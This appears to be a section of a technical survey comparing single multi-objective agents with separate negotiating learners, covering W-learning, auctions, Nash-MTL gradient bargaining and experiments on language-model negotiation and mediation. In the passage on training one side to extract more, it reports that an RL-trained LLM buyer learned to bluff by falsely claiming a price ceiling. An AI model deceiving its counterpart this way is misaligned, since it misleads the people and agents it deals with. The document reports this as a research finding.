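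Halfway through each run of the second experiment, the fourth level was fixed at 20, a value neither design had encountered before. Across 50 runs of each design, the separate learners kept the other three levels stable, while the single agent's other levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain part of this difference. If d is a level's distance from its target, the single agent's reward was the reduction in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), while each separate learner's reward was the reduction in its own d². Fixing the fourth level at 20 makes d₄ equal to 15. If another level is 1 away from its target, correcting it still earns its separate learner 1, but earns the single agent √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. Before the fourth level was fixed, the single agent would have earned 1 for the same correction if the remaining levels were on target. Fixing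 the level therefore almost removed the single agent's reward for correcting the others. A single agent rewarded for reducing the plain sum of the d² terms would have kept that reward, but the 2022 experiments don't include one.

The group's follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers a wider range of environments. The separate learners again explored without added randomness and coped better with change than a single multi-objective agent, and they kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes their advantage to this exploration and to a more efficient internal representation of the task.

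*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies in support of keeping objectives separate. However, the 2022 arbitrator does combine the objectives, by adding up Q-values when it picks an action. The learners also don't bargain, since they have no disagreement point and can't reject the arbitrator's choice. The experiments are stronger evidence for separate learning than for any particular way of settling conflicts.

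### Deep W-Networks

W-learning has a modern version, the Deep W-Network, in which neural networks estimate both the Q-values and the losses. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, used one to choose between 42 configurations of a web server. The objectives were a short response time and a low cost, with costs that the experimenters made up so that the two would conflict. They compared it with a single deep Q-learning agent and a simpler trial-and-error method, both of which used the sum of the two rewards. The table gives averages for the last hundred steps, with standard deviations, and lower is better:

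| Method | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep W-Network | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 |
| Single deep Q-learning agent | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| Simple trial and error | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 |

The Deep W-Network was about 5% faster than the single agent but cost 21% more, so neither was better on both objectives. The network's results also varied much more because it kept switching between configurations. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are within the range of uncertainty, and the test had only eight runs. It shows that W-learning can run a real server program, but gives little reason to prefer W-learning to a single agent.

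### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the advantage of separate learners depends heavily on how well the experimenters set up the single agent. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) simulated a recycling plant with two tasks, sorting materials and pressing full containers into bales. The sorting agent had 2 actions and the pressing agent had 11, so a single agent controlling both had to choose among 22 combinations.

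At first, the agents could waste steps on impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy. The separate agents did better than the single agent, though all scored below zero. When the experimenters blocked impossible actions, every agent improved greatly and the single agent came out slightly ahead. A simple hand-written rule beat them all in both conditions.

This evidence about a shared body is indirect, because the two agents controlled different machines and never competed for the same action. It is also limited as evidence about learning, because Maus and colleagues trained each design from only one random starting point. Each of the two separate agents trained for 100,000 steps, and the single agent had the same number of steps to learn both tasks.

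Shabadi and Mallik tested learners that do compete for one body. Besides the cat-feeding robot, they used two Atari games, Assault and Air-raid, with a separate learner for each enemy ship. They also ran a Deep W-Network on all three tasks. These are the average scores over ten runs:

| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, all bidders pay | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
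| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single agent (best version for cat feeding) | 51.8 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-Network | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The Deep W-Network came last on every task, so separate learners are not enough on their own. The auctions resemble W-learning in that a learner's bid should reflect how much it would gain from control. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner pays, the learner with the most to gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, provided its lead and the bid limit are large enough. Without a charge for bids, all the learners overbid and performance falls.

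The auction learners also avoid the illusion of control, because they learn from what happens while the whole group controls the body, including when they lose the auction. The Deep W-Network's Q-values and losses are both calculated as if a learner will choose every action from the next step onward. That could help explain its low scores, although Shabadi and Mallik caution that their tests don't isolate the cause.

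However, auctions are still sensitive to reward scales. Multiplying a learner's rewards by ten makes control worth ten times as much to it but doesn't change the charge for a given bid, so higher bids become worthwhile.

The Atari results support bidding less strongly than the scores suggest. In Assault, most bids were zero, so the arbitrator chose almost at random between tied learners. Shabadi and Mallik think the gain there may come mainly from splitting up the objectives. One possible reason is that the learners shared a network, which received a separate learning signal for each objective from the same experience. In Air-raid, the single agent scored about 350 points lower, but this is weak evidence because its scores had a standard deviation of 1,170 between runs.

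Shabadi and Mallik also tried a task with different kinds of objectives, in which the robot had to feed cats with priorities from 1 to 4 and keep its battery charged. On average, the auction earned 195 priority points and let the battery run out 0.07 times, compared with 112 points and 3.8 times for a single agent. But the charging learner's bids received a boost that depended on the battery level, whereas the single agent maximized an unweighted sum of the rewards. A single agent with a similar emphasis on charging might have closed much of the gap, as urgency weighting did in the original cat-feeding task.

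## Bargaining rules for weighting objectives in training

In the cat-feeding task, weighting the rewards by urgency made a poorly performing single agent competitive. The experimenters chose that weighting by hand, but a bargaining rule can set the weights instead and revise them at every training step. Training still produces one multi-objective agent, though the procedure treats each objective as a party to a negotiation.

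### Gradients as parties

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps. An objective's gradient g points in the direction that improves the objective fastest, and its length is the rate of improvement in that direction. A small step s improves the objective by about g·s, the inner product of g and s, which for a given step length is largest when they point the same way. If training adds up the gradients, the objective with the longest gradient dominates.

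Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, proposed Nash-MTL, which picks each step by the Nash rule. The parties can agree on any step up to a fixed length, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters alone. Maximizing the product of the improvements is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms:

log(g₁·s) + log(g₂·s) + …

The best step has the full length, because lengthening a step that helps every objective helps them all more. After that, only turning the step can raise the sum. Turning stops helping when the slope of the sum points the same way as s:

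g₁/(g₁·s) + g₂/(g₂·s) + …

So s is a weighted sum of the gradients. Apart from an overall scale, each weight αᵢ is 1 divided by that objective's improvement, the same formula that gave the fleet's weights for the Nash solution. Replacing s with α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … gives one equation for each objective:

α₁(gᵢ·g₁) + α₂(gᵢ·g₂) + … = 1/αᵢ

In short form this is Gα = 1/α, where G is the table of inner products between the gradients.

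If two gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 10, the equations reduce to α₁ = 1/α₁ and 100α₂ = 1/α₂. The weights are 1 and 0.1, so both objectives contribute equally to the step, and each improves at 71% of the fastest rate possible for a step of that size. If the gradients were added without weights, the second objective would improve at 99.5% of its fastest rate and the first at 10%.

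With two objectives, Nash-MTL always scales the gradients to equal length and adds them, as Navon and colleagues point out. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would choose the same step, because the scaling puts the two objectives in identical positions. The choice between the rules matters only with three or more objectives. Suppose three gradients have length 1, the first two nearly agree (their inner product is 0.9), and the third is perpendicular to both. A plain sum improves the first two objectives at 87% of their fastest rates and the third at 46%. Nash-MTL lowers the weights on the first two to 0.73, because a step along either gradient also improves the other objective, and the rates become 80% and 58%. Kalai-Smorodinsky would give all three 70%.

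*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) allows unequal priorities by multiplying each logarithm by a priority p, which has to be chosen separately. When the gradients are perpendicular, an objective with four times the priority of another contributes twice as much to the step.

Each of these bargains covers one small step, with the current parameters as the disagreement point, so a series of them need not end at the Nash solution for the whole task. If the fleet's speed and energy saved were themselves the two parameters, every step from (0, 0) would raise both equally, and training would reach the frontier at (0.618, 0.618), not at the Nash solution of (0.577, 0.667). Training from (0.3, 0) would end at about (0.745, 0.445). Navon and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where no small step improves every objective. That point is on the Pareto frontier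 if all the losses (the errors that training reduces) are convex. The fluid-flow method of Foglia and colleagues is closer to a single bargain, because it measures every improvement in its second phase from the same disagreement point.

### How much rescaling explains

Navon and colleagues included a baseline that helps isolate the effect of rescaling. It minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which divides each task's gradient by its current loss and ignores how the gradients interact. The table shows how much worse each method scored, on average, than separate models each trained on one task. A negative number means the shared model scored better on average.

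| Benchmark | Objectives | Plain sum | Rescaling by loss | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 (properties of molecules) | 11 | 177.6% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| NYUv2 (indoor images) | 3 | 5.6% | 4.4% | −4.0% |
| Cityscapes (street images) | 2 | 22.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% |

Rescaling by loss achieved 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum on QM9, 54% on Cityscapes and 12% on NYUv2. The NYUv2 result is the best evidence that the bargaining rule adds something beyond rescaling.

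The Cityscapes result is a reason for caution. Navon and colleagues also ran IMTL-G, which looks for a step at the same angle to every gradient. With two objectives, this is the same direction that Nash-MTL picks, yet IMTL-G did worse, scoring 11.1% against Nash-MTL's 6.8%. That score came from applying IMTL-G to gradients at one internal layer, as its inventors suggest. It did even worse on the gradients of the shared parameters, which Nash-MTL uses. Evidently something other than the step's direction, such as chance or the step's length, can shift these scores by four points, about half of Nash-MTL's lead over rescaling on NYUv2. A method that sets weights from estimates of each task's uncertainty did better than both on Cityscapes, at 5.9%.

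Nash-MTL's most impressive result came from a simulated robot with ten tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a window. A plain shared network succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 91% for Nash-MTL and 90% for ten separate agents. Because the robot does one task at a time, the tasks compete for the network's capacity but not over which action to take. The experiment therefore shows that better weighting can keep tasks from interfering with each other's training, but it doesn't test trade-offs between objectives such as speed and energy.

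### Equal fractions of the possible improvement

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to a model that has to serve several groups of people. Each group is a party. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and the ideal point comes from the best model for each group alone. A group's relative improvement is

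(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

and training maximizes the smallest of these fractions.

One example is a model that predicts income from age in North Dakota. Age is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers, so if the possible improvement is 1 for non-white workers, it is about 0.1 for white workers. Minimax regret, a common alternative, minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's best model, which leaves both groups about 0.18 short. That is a relative improvement of 82% for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, which is worse than predicting the average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both groups 57%, and it never leaves a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models.

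Such imbalances are common. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping.

Han and colleagues traced the frontier by fitting linear models with 10,001 fixed weightings of the two groups. They then used the bargaining rule to pick one of those weightings, so nothing had to change during training. The same approach would take a lot of computation for a large neural network, because it requires finding the best model for each party first. They suggest evaluating language models on several benchmarks as a future use, but their experiments cover only income prediction.

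### Tests on language models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested Nash-MTL as one of nine existing methods for training language models on several rewards. In the main task, small models answered math problems and earned separate rewards for correctness, clear steps, and keeping answers shorter than the running average length of earlier ones.

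On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL made the answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points below its peak. The same happened with every other existing method except one that never learned the task. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only equal fixed weights caused such a fall. Nash-MTL avoided it, as did methods that adapt the weights without a bargaining rule. These comparisons rest on single runs.

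When Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 model for accuracy alone, it got 53.5% of the problems right with answers of about 505 tokens (words or pieces of words). With equal weights on all three rewards, it got 35.9% right in about 113 tokens. The first result is more accurate and the second is shorter, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the compromise was bad. A reward for beating the running average also keeps pushing answers to get shorter.

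Lu and Jiang also found that the objectives' gradients rarely conflicted and became nearly perpendicular as training went on. When gradients are nearly perpendicular, Nash-MTL does little more than scale them to equal length. This could do harm, because an objective that has stopped improving tends to have a short, noisy gradient, and scaling it up amplifies the noise.

*Pareto-Lenient Consensus*, the method in *Beyond Compromise*, changes the weights token by token. For each token, training estimates an advantage on every objective, meaning how much better or worse than expected the answer will score with that token. If a token has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the two cancel under equal weights and the model learns nothing. Pareto-Lenient Consensus shrinks the negative advantage when the other objectives gain overall, multiplying it by

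2/(1 + e^(S/τ))

where S is the others' weighted gain and a small τ makes the rule stricter.

This is closer to majority rule than to bargaining, because it has no disagreement point and gives no objective a veto. With equal weights and τ = 0.05, a token that scores −1 for harmlessness and +0.2 for helpfulness counts as +0.08, although its weighted sum is −0.4. The paper argues that such sacrifices are temporary and let training escape poor compromises. A designer concerned about rare but serious harms might not accept this argument.

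In the main test, on Llama-3.1-8B, an AI judge gave the method 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. The best multi-objective baseline, which searches for training steps that improve every objective, scored 5.18 and 8.87. But a model trained on just one of the two objectives had a higher average than all the multi-objective baselines, so beating them was not a demanding test. These baselines also did not include Nash-MTL.

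Comparing different values of τ is more informative. With τ = 5, which is close to a plain weighted sum, the scores for humor and helpfulness were 0.27 and 1.50. With τ = 0.01 they were 0.97 and 1.71, better on both. However, τ = 0.5 gave a lower total than either, so the benefit depends on careful tuning or is partly noise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, steer a frozen model as it generates text. In economics, common agency means that several principals pay the same agent. Here the objectives are the principals and the model is the agent. Each objective offers a payment for each candidate next token, up to its own weighted score for that token. The model's probabilities shift toward tokens with high total payments but stay close to their original values. Each objective adjusts its offers to maximize its value minus its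 payments, until none would gain by changing its offers.

Chen and colleagues prove that the outcome maximizes the user's weighted sum of scores minus penalties for departing from the original model. One agent could therefore maximize this quantity directly. The game differs from an ordinary weighted sum only in its penalties, which grow with the number of objectives.

The method's advantage over baselines varies a great deal between tasks. For helpfulness and harmlessness on the model Alpaca-7B, its hypervolume was 261, against 114 for the best baseline. With humor as a third objective and a different model, its hypervolume was 7.26, against 7.17 for the baseline. In that setting, it did worse than the baseline when the weights covered only harmlessness and humor. Given the theorem, a weighted sum with better-tuned penalties might achieve much of the larger gain.

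### Tuned fixed weights

Two papers from 2022 argued that specialized multi-task methods look good mainly because their baselines are weak. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin and colleagues) found that a plain sum of the losses matched or beat these methods when trained with the standard regularization and stabilization techniques from single-task learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin and colleagues) found no improvement over properly tuned weighted sums. The objection applies to the Nash-MTL experiments, where the plain sum gave every loss the same weight.

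Lu and Jiang later ran a test on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They measured helpfulness crudely, as the number of words capped at 150, so it conflicts directly with conciseness. Their method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its reward correlates too weakly with the training signal.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
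| Equal fixed weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed weights, 55% on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| COVER's average weights, held fixed | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |

Nash-MTL did worse than equal fixed weights on two objectives and better on one. Its helpfulness score also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.307 over three runs, compared with 0.032 for equal weights. Nash-MTL applies the Nash rule at each step, but it did not score best by that rule overall. With fallbacks of zero, the product of the three average scores is 0.41 for Nash-MTL, 0.45 for equal weights and 0.58 for the weights that favor helpfulness.

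The last two rows test whether changing weights during training helps. Models trained with COVER followed more instructions than models trained with COVER's average weights held fixed, and Lu and Jiang conclude that the timing of the changes matters. The evidence is modest, because the fixed version scored higher on helpfulness and each method had only three runs. In the robot tasks, Nash-MTL's weights did not need recomputing at every step. Recomputing them every 100 steps instead lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%, which is within the margin of error, and cut the training time per episode from 40.7 seconds to 7.9, close to the plain sum's 7.3.

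Rescaling has the strongest support of the three possible explanations. It is all that Nash-MTL does with two objectives, and it accounts for most of the gain on QM9. Changing the weights during training probably helps on some models, as the Qwen3 results suggest, though nobody compared those runs with tuned fixed weights. The evidence for the Nash product itself comes mostly from NYUv2. A convincing test would use at least three objectives and compare the Nash product with tuned fixed weights applied to gradients of equal length. Until someone runs that test, a designer has good reason to try equal-length gradients with tuned fixed weights first, because that method is simpler.

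## What negotiation between AI agents costs

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both assume that the parties will reach a deal. Real negotiators can haggle for too long, bluff, and walk away from deals that would have helped both sides. A single multi-objective agent avoids these losses because it has nobody to bargain with. Separate agents are worth building only if they have other advantages that make up for the losses.

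### Private information and bluffing

In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, the parties agree at once because each knows the other's scores and patience. Without that knowledge, a buyer can gain by understating what an item is worth to it, and a seller can gain by overstating its costs. They can also use delay as a tactic. A buyer who values the item highly loses the most by waiting, so holding out for several rounds is believable evidence that a buyer won't pay much.

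In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure fully solves this problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and the two valuations are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap. If both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
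- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The theorem covers haggling, auctions and mediation alike.

In a simplified example, a seller's cost is either $0 or $80, a buyer's value is either $20 or $100, and all four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile in three of them, with gains of $20, $100 and $20, so the average gain across all four combinations is $35.

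A buyer with a value of $100 can pretend that its value is $20. It then trades only with the $0 seller, which happens half the time, but it pays at most $20, so it gains at least $40 on average. To keep this buyer honest, a procedure must let it gain at least that much by telling the truth. In the same way, a $0 seller can pretend that its cost is $80 and sell half the time for at least $80, so it must also gain at least $40. Half of all buyers and half of all sellers can do this, so the procedure has to give out an average of at least $40 per pair. The trades create an average of only $35 per pair, so either some worthwhile trades don't happen or an outsider adds $5 per pair.

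When the seller has two possible costs and the buyer has two possible values, prices can sometimes be set so that every worthwhile trade happens. Suppose the seller's cost is $0 or $60 and the buyer's value is $40 or $100, all equally likely. Trades then create an average of $45 per buyer-seller pair, which covers the $30 needed to give both sides a reason to be honest. When costs and values vary continuously over overlapping ranges, trades always create less than the amount needed.

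The loss can be moderate. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with a value of $50 offers about $42 and a seller with a cost of $30 asks for $45, so they miss a gain of $20. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. That rules out 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so the pairs still get 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better in this case.

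A designer who builds both agents can get around the theorem. The designer can read each agent's reward function, so the scores don't have to be private. The designer could also cover the $5 shortfall with extra reward, which costs no money. The problem returns when an agent learns things the designer can't observe, or when different companies own the agents.

### Different ideas of a fair split

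Agents can also fail to agree when they know each other's scores perfectly. Suppose the delivery fleet has its new vans, and the speed agent accepts only the Nash solution, (0.908, 0.545), while the energy agent accepts only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (0.681, 0.681). Each agent follows a reasonable rule, but they end up at (0, 0), which is far worse than either proposal under both rules.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this kind of failure in small games. They had in mind companies that train their agents separately and then let them interact. In one game, two players earn something only if they choose the same action. One action gives the higher total, and the other gives more to the worse-off player. Some agents learned to maximize a particular measure of joint welfare, such as the total score or one that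 penalizes inequality, and to punish a partner who cheated.

In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents that used the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that used different measures did much worse. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, some agents treated a partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

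Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable measures and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following another one. Coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either measure always gives way to one that accepts only its favorite, so each company has a reason to make its own agent stubborn. A designer who builds both agents can avoid this by giving them the same rule.

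### How well language models negotiate

By 2026, language models could nearly always reach a deal with each other in simple two-party negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, and their deals realized 95.4% of the best possible surplus (the total gain from trade) before any charge for delay.

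The agents were slow, though, averaging 2.98 rounds when perfectly rational players would have taken 1.25. With the discount factors in the experiment, they lost 21–34% of the best possible surplus to delay. Liang and Xu treat this discounting as a stress test, since a round between two programs may take only seconds. The loss would be real for two agents that have to settle a van's route while the van is moving.

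The most capable models negotiated for more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but made better deals, realizing 98.9% of the surplus against 91.0%. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did.

The division of the surplus depended on choices that a designer might not think of as setting priorities. When two models from the same company negotiated, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The discount factors written into the prompts had a larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. Patience acted as a weight, as in Rubinstein's model, and here it was set by a line in the prompt. Assigning a different model to each objective could have a similar effect.

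Trading among three parties is harder. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each player ten chips of each color and private values for most colors. The players took turns proposing swaps, for a total of nine proposals. In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum possible surplus and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Programs built for the game, which updated their beliefs after every acceptance or refusal, achieved up to 80% across the versions.

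GPT-4o is an old model, so the 62% probably understates what current models can do. The benchmark is still informative because it is what one agent could achieve if it knew everyone's values. It is the best division of the chips in which nobody loses, calculated with a standard optimization method. The groups fell short of it partly because their values were private and partly because they had only nine proposals.

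*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) found that agents reached agreement slightly more often under a fixed protocol of offers and replies than in free conversation. Agreement rose from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93.3% to 100% for another, a difference of only one or two deals, since each condition had 30 negotiations. The paper also found that a procedure that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee honest agents. In an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy, one model did so every time, but the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close to that value.

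### Training one side to extract more

The case for objective-specific agents depends partly on what training for a single goal does to a negotiator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over everyday products against a fixed seller. If P is the price, B the buyer's budget and C the seller's cost, the buyer's reward for a deal was

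(B − P) / |B − C|

When a profitable deal was possible, the buyer's score was its share of the available surplus. The buyer scored zero if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between training steps 12 and 20, it pushed for such low prices that the seller kept walking away. It then learned to concede a little, and later to combine low offers with persuasion. By the end of training, its average reward had risen from 0.01 to 0.77, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 73% to 92%.

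The agent learned, among other things, to bluff. In one negotiation over a beauty product, the buyer had a budget of $56. It opened at $10, gradually raised its offer to $30 and claimed it could go no higher, and the seller accepted.

The greedier strategy was more wasteful against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that the buyer had not trained against. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 acting as the buyer.

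| Buyer | Buyer's average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 91.4% |

If every possible deal is worth 1 in total, the pair's combined gain was about 0.75 with the trained buyer and 0.91 with GPT-5.4. The trained buyer more than doubled its own gain, while the seller's fell from roughly 0.73 to 0.34. Because Liu and colleagues trained only one side, the experiment doesn't show whether training both would lead them to cooperate or to deadlock more often.

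### Agents that look for a joint answer

In other experiments, agents with conflicting aims look for a solution they can all support. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) gave three language-model agents different roles in a moral dilemma: the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party. The paper tested four increasingly structured procedures on five dilemmas.

| Procedure | Debates in which all three agents agreed |
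|---|---|
| Debate over a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debate in which agents can suggest new actions and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% |
| Agents respond to the moderator's synthesis | 0% |
| Moderator combines the requested changes, then agents vote yes or no | 95% |

At the third stage, no agent rejected the synthesis outright, but each wanted a different change, so none of the debates ended in full agreement. The moderator then wrote a proposal that addressed nearly all the requests, and the agents could only accept or reject it.

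The 95% figure is based on the 82 debates that reached a vote, 78 of which ended unanimously. The experiment began with 100 debates, so 78% of all debates ended in a unanimous vote. In a second set of 60 debates over everyday dilemmas, 22 ended in agreement before a vote, and 35 of the other 38 ended in a unanimous vote.

Part of this success comes from the form of the vote. An agent that would still prefer a small change can only vote yes or no, and a program playing a role loses nothing by voting yes. Cooper and Velásquez warn that such agreement is not the same as consent from real stakeholders. They also didn't score how well the final proposals served each role, so the votes don't show that the compromises were good. The moderator did most of the reconciling between aims, which is the job of a multi-objective agent.

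Training can also make agents agree more readily. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model argued from opposing positions, such as minimizing cost and maximizing quality. Another model scored their final answer, and they received no reward if they failed to agree within seven turns. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

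They compared the negotiation-trained model with one trained alone on open-ended questions. An AI judge preferred the negotiation-trained model's way of resolving conflicts in 68–73% of comparisons. When judged on the broader quality both models had been trained for, the two were about equal on conflict questions, but the negotiation-trained model lost about 60% of comparisons on open-ended ones. The conflict questions resembled its training material, which gave it an advantage. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of practicing on dilemmas, and that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise.

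### A neutral model that serves both sides

A go-between can hear both sides in private and look for terms that suit them both. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested this with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model interviewed each person confidentially after the pair had reached a deal, then proposed a revised one. The revision took effect only if both people accepted it.

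Both did so in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without the model. The model did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added terms that the participants had rarely thought to include, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

The procedure works well partly because the first deal is the disagreement point, meaning the deal that stands if either side refuses the revision. A buyer who hid an urgent deadline while haggling over the price can therefore safely mention it now. Earlier software offered a similar second stage but made the parties reopen their talks. According to Yang and Nyarko, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient first deal improved it that way.

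The comparison group had no interview, so the attention of being interviewed may have raised satisfaction scores as much as the new terms did. The experimenters told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, which removed some of the usual reasons to bluff. Agents trained only to raise their own scores might exaggerate their needs to a neutral model.

Still, the arrangement suggests a compromise between the two designs. Objective-specific agents could report their requirements, one model could write the proposal, and each agent could veto it. This avoids long rounds of offers, and the veto keeps every objective from doing worse than its fallback.

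### One agent or many at equal cost

Several agents usually use more computing than one, so a fair comparison has to give both designs the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that one agent should then do at least as well. Let C be everything the single agent can read, Y the right answer, and M a message that one agent writes from C and passes to another. Since M is made from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

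I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that has *C* could always write *M* itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it.

The test of this argument used questions that require linking several facts. Each design had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for a chain of agents. In the debate design, two agents answer the question and criticize each other's answers, and a third step combines their work. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions.

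| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, the single agent kept a clear lead over the sequential agents, but its lead over debate nearly disappeared. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential agents considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which may explain why they did worse. This led them to the right answer on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but the single agent was right on 124 that they got wrong.

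The information argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of everything it reads. When the experimenters hid 70% of the text or replaced it with random tokens, the sequential agents did better than the single agent.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, using 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 64.3% right in one pass. When each method was allowed up to about 20 times as much computing, voting among independent answers from the same model scored 68.7%, debate scored 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents scored highest at 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a last copy combines them.

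With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence and the 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is only somewhat stronger. The baselines also differ, because Tran and Kiela's single agent could use all its allotted computing for one long chain of reasoning, while the single model in the MMLU-Pro test could use more computing only by answering again or revising its answer. Revising made it less accurate than answering once.

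*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) presents a model that explains how both camps can be right. A long task makes a single agent carry more and more text, which raises its error rate. Handing the task to a fresh agent replaces that text with a summary, which may leave out something important. Several agents do better than one when the errors they avoid outweigh the errors that the handoffs add.

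Their illustration is an agent that checks a ledger, where each transaction adds 400 tokens. They measure errors as a loss, which for small values is roughly the probability of failure. In the example, every 400 tokens of extra text add 0.002 to the loss at each step. At step t, a single agent is carrying t − 1 more transactions than a fresh agent would, so over L steps its extra loss is

0.002 × (0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) = 0.001 × L(L − 1)

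Using a new agent for every step requires L − 1 handoffs, each of which costs 0.0215, including the cost of reading the summary. Dividing both totals by L − 1 shows that separate agents have the lower total cost when 0.001 × L is more than 0.0215, or from 22 transactions onward. If extra text did no harm, the handoffs would never reduce the total cost, which agrees with Tran and Kiela.

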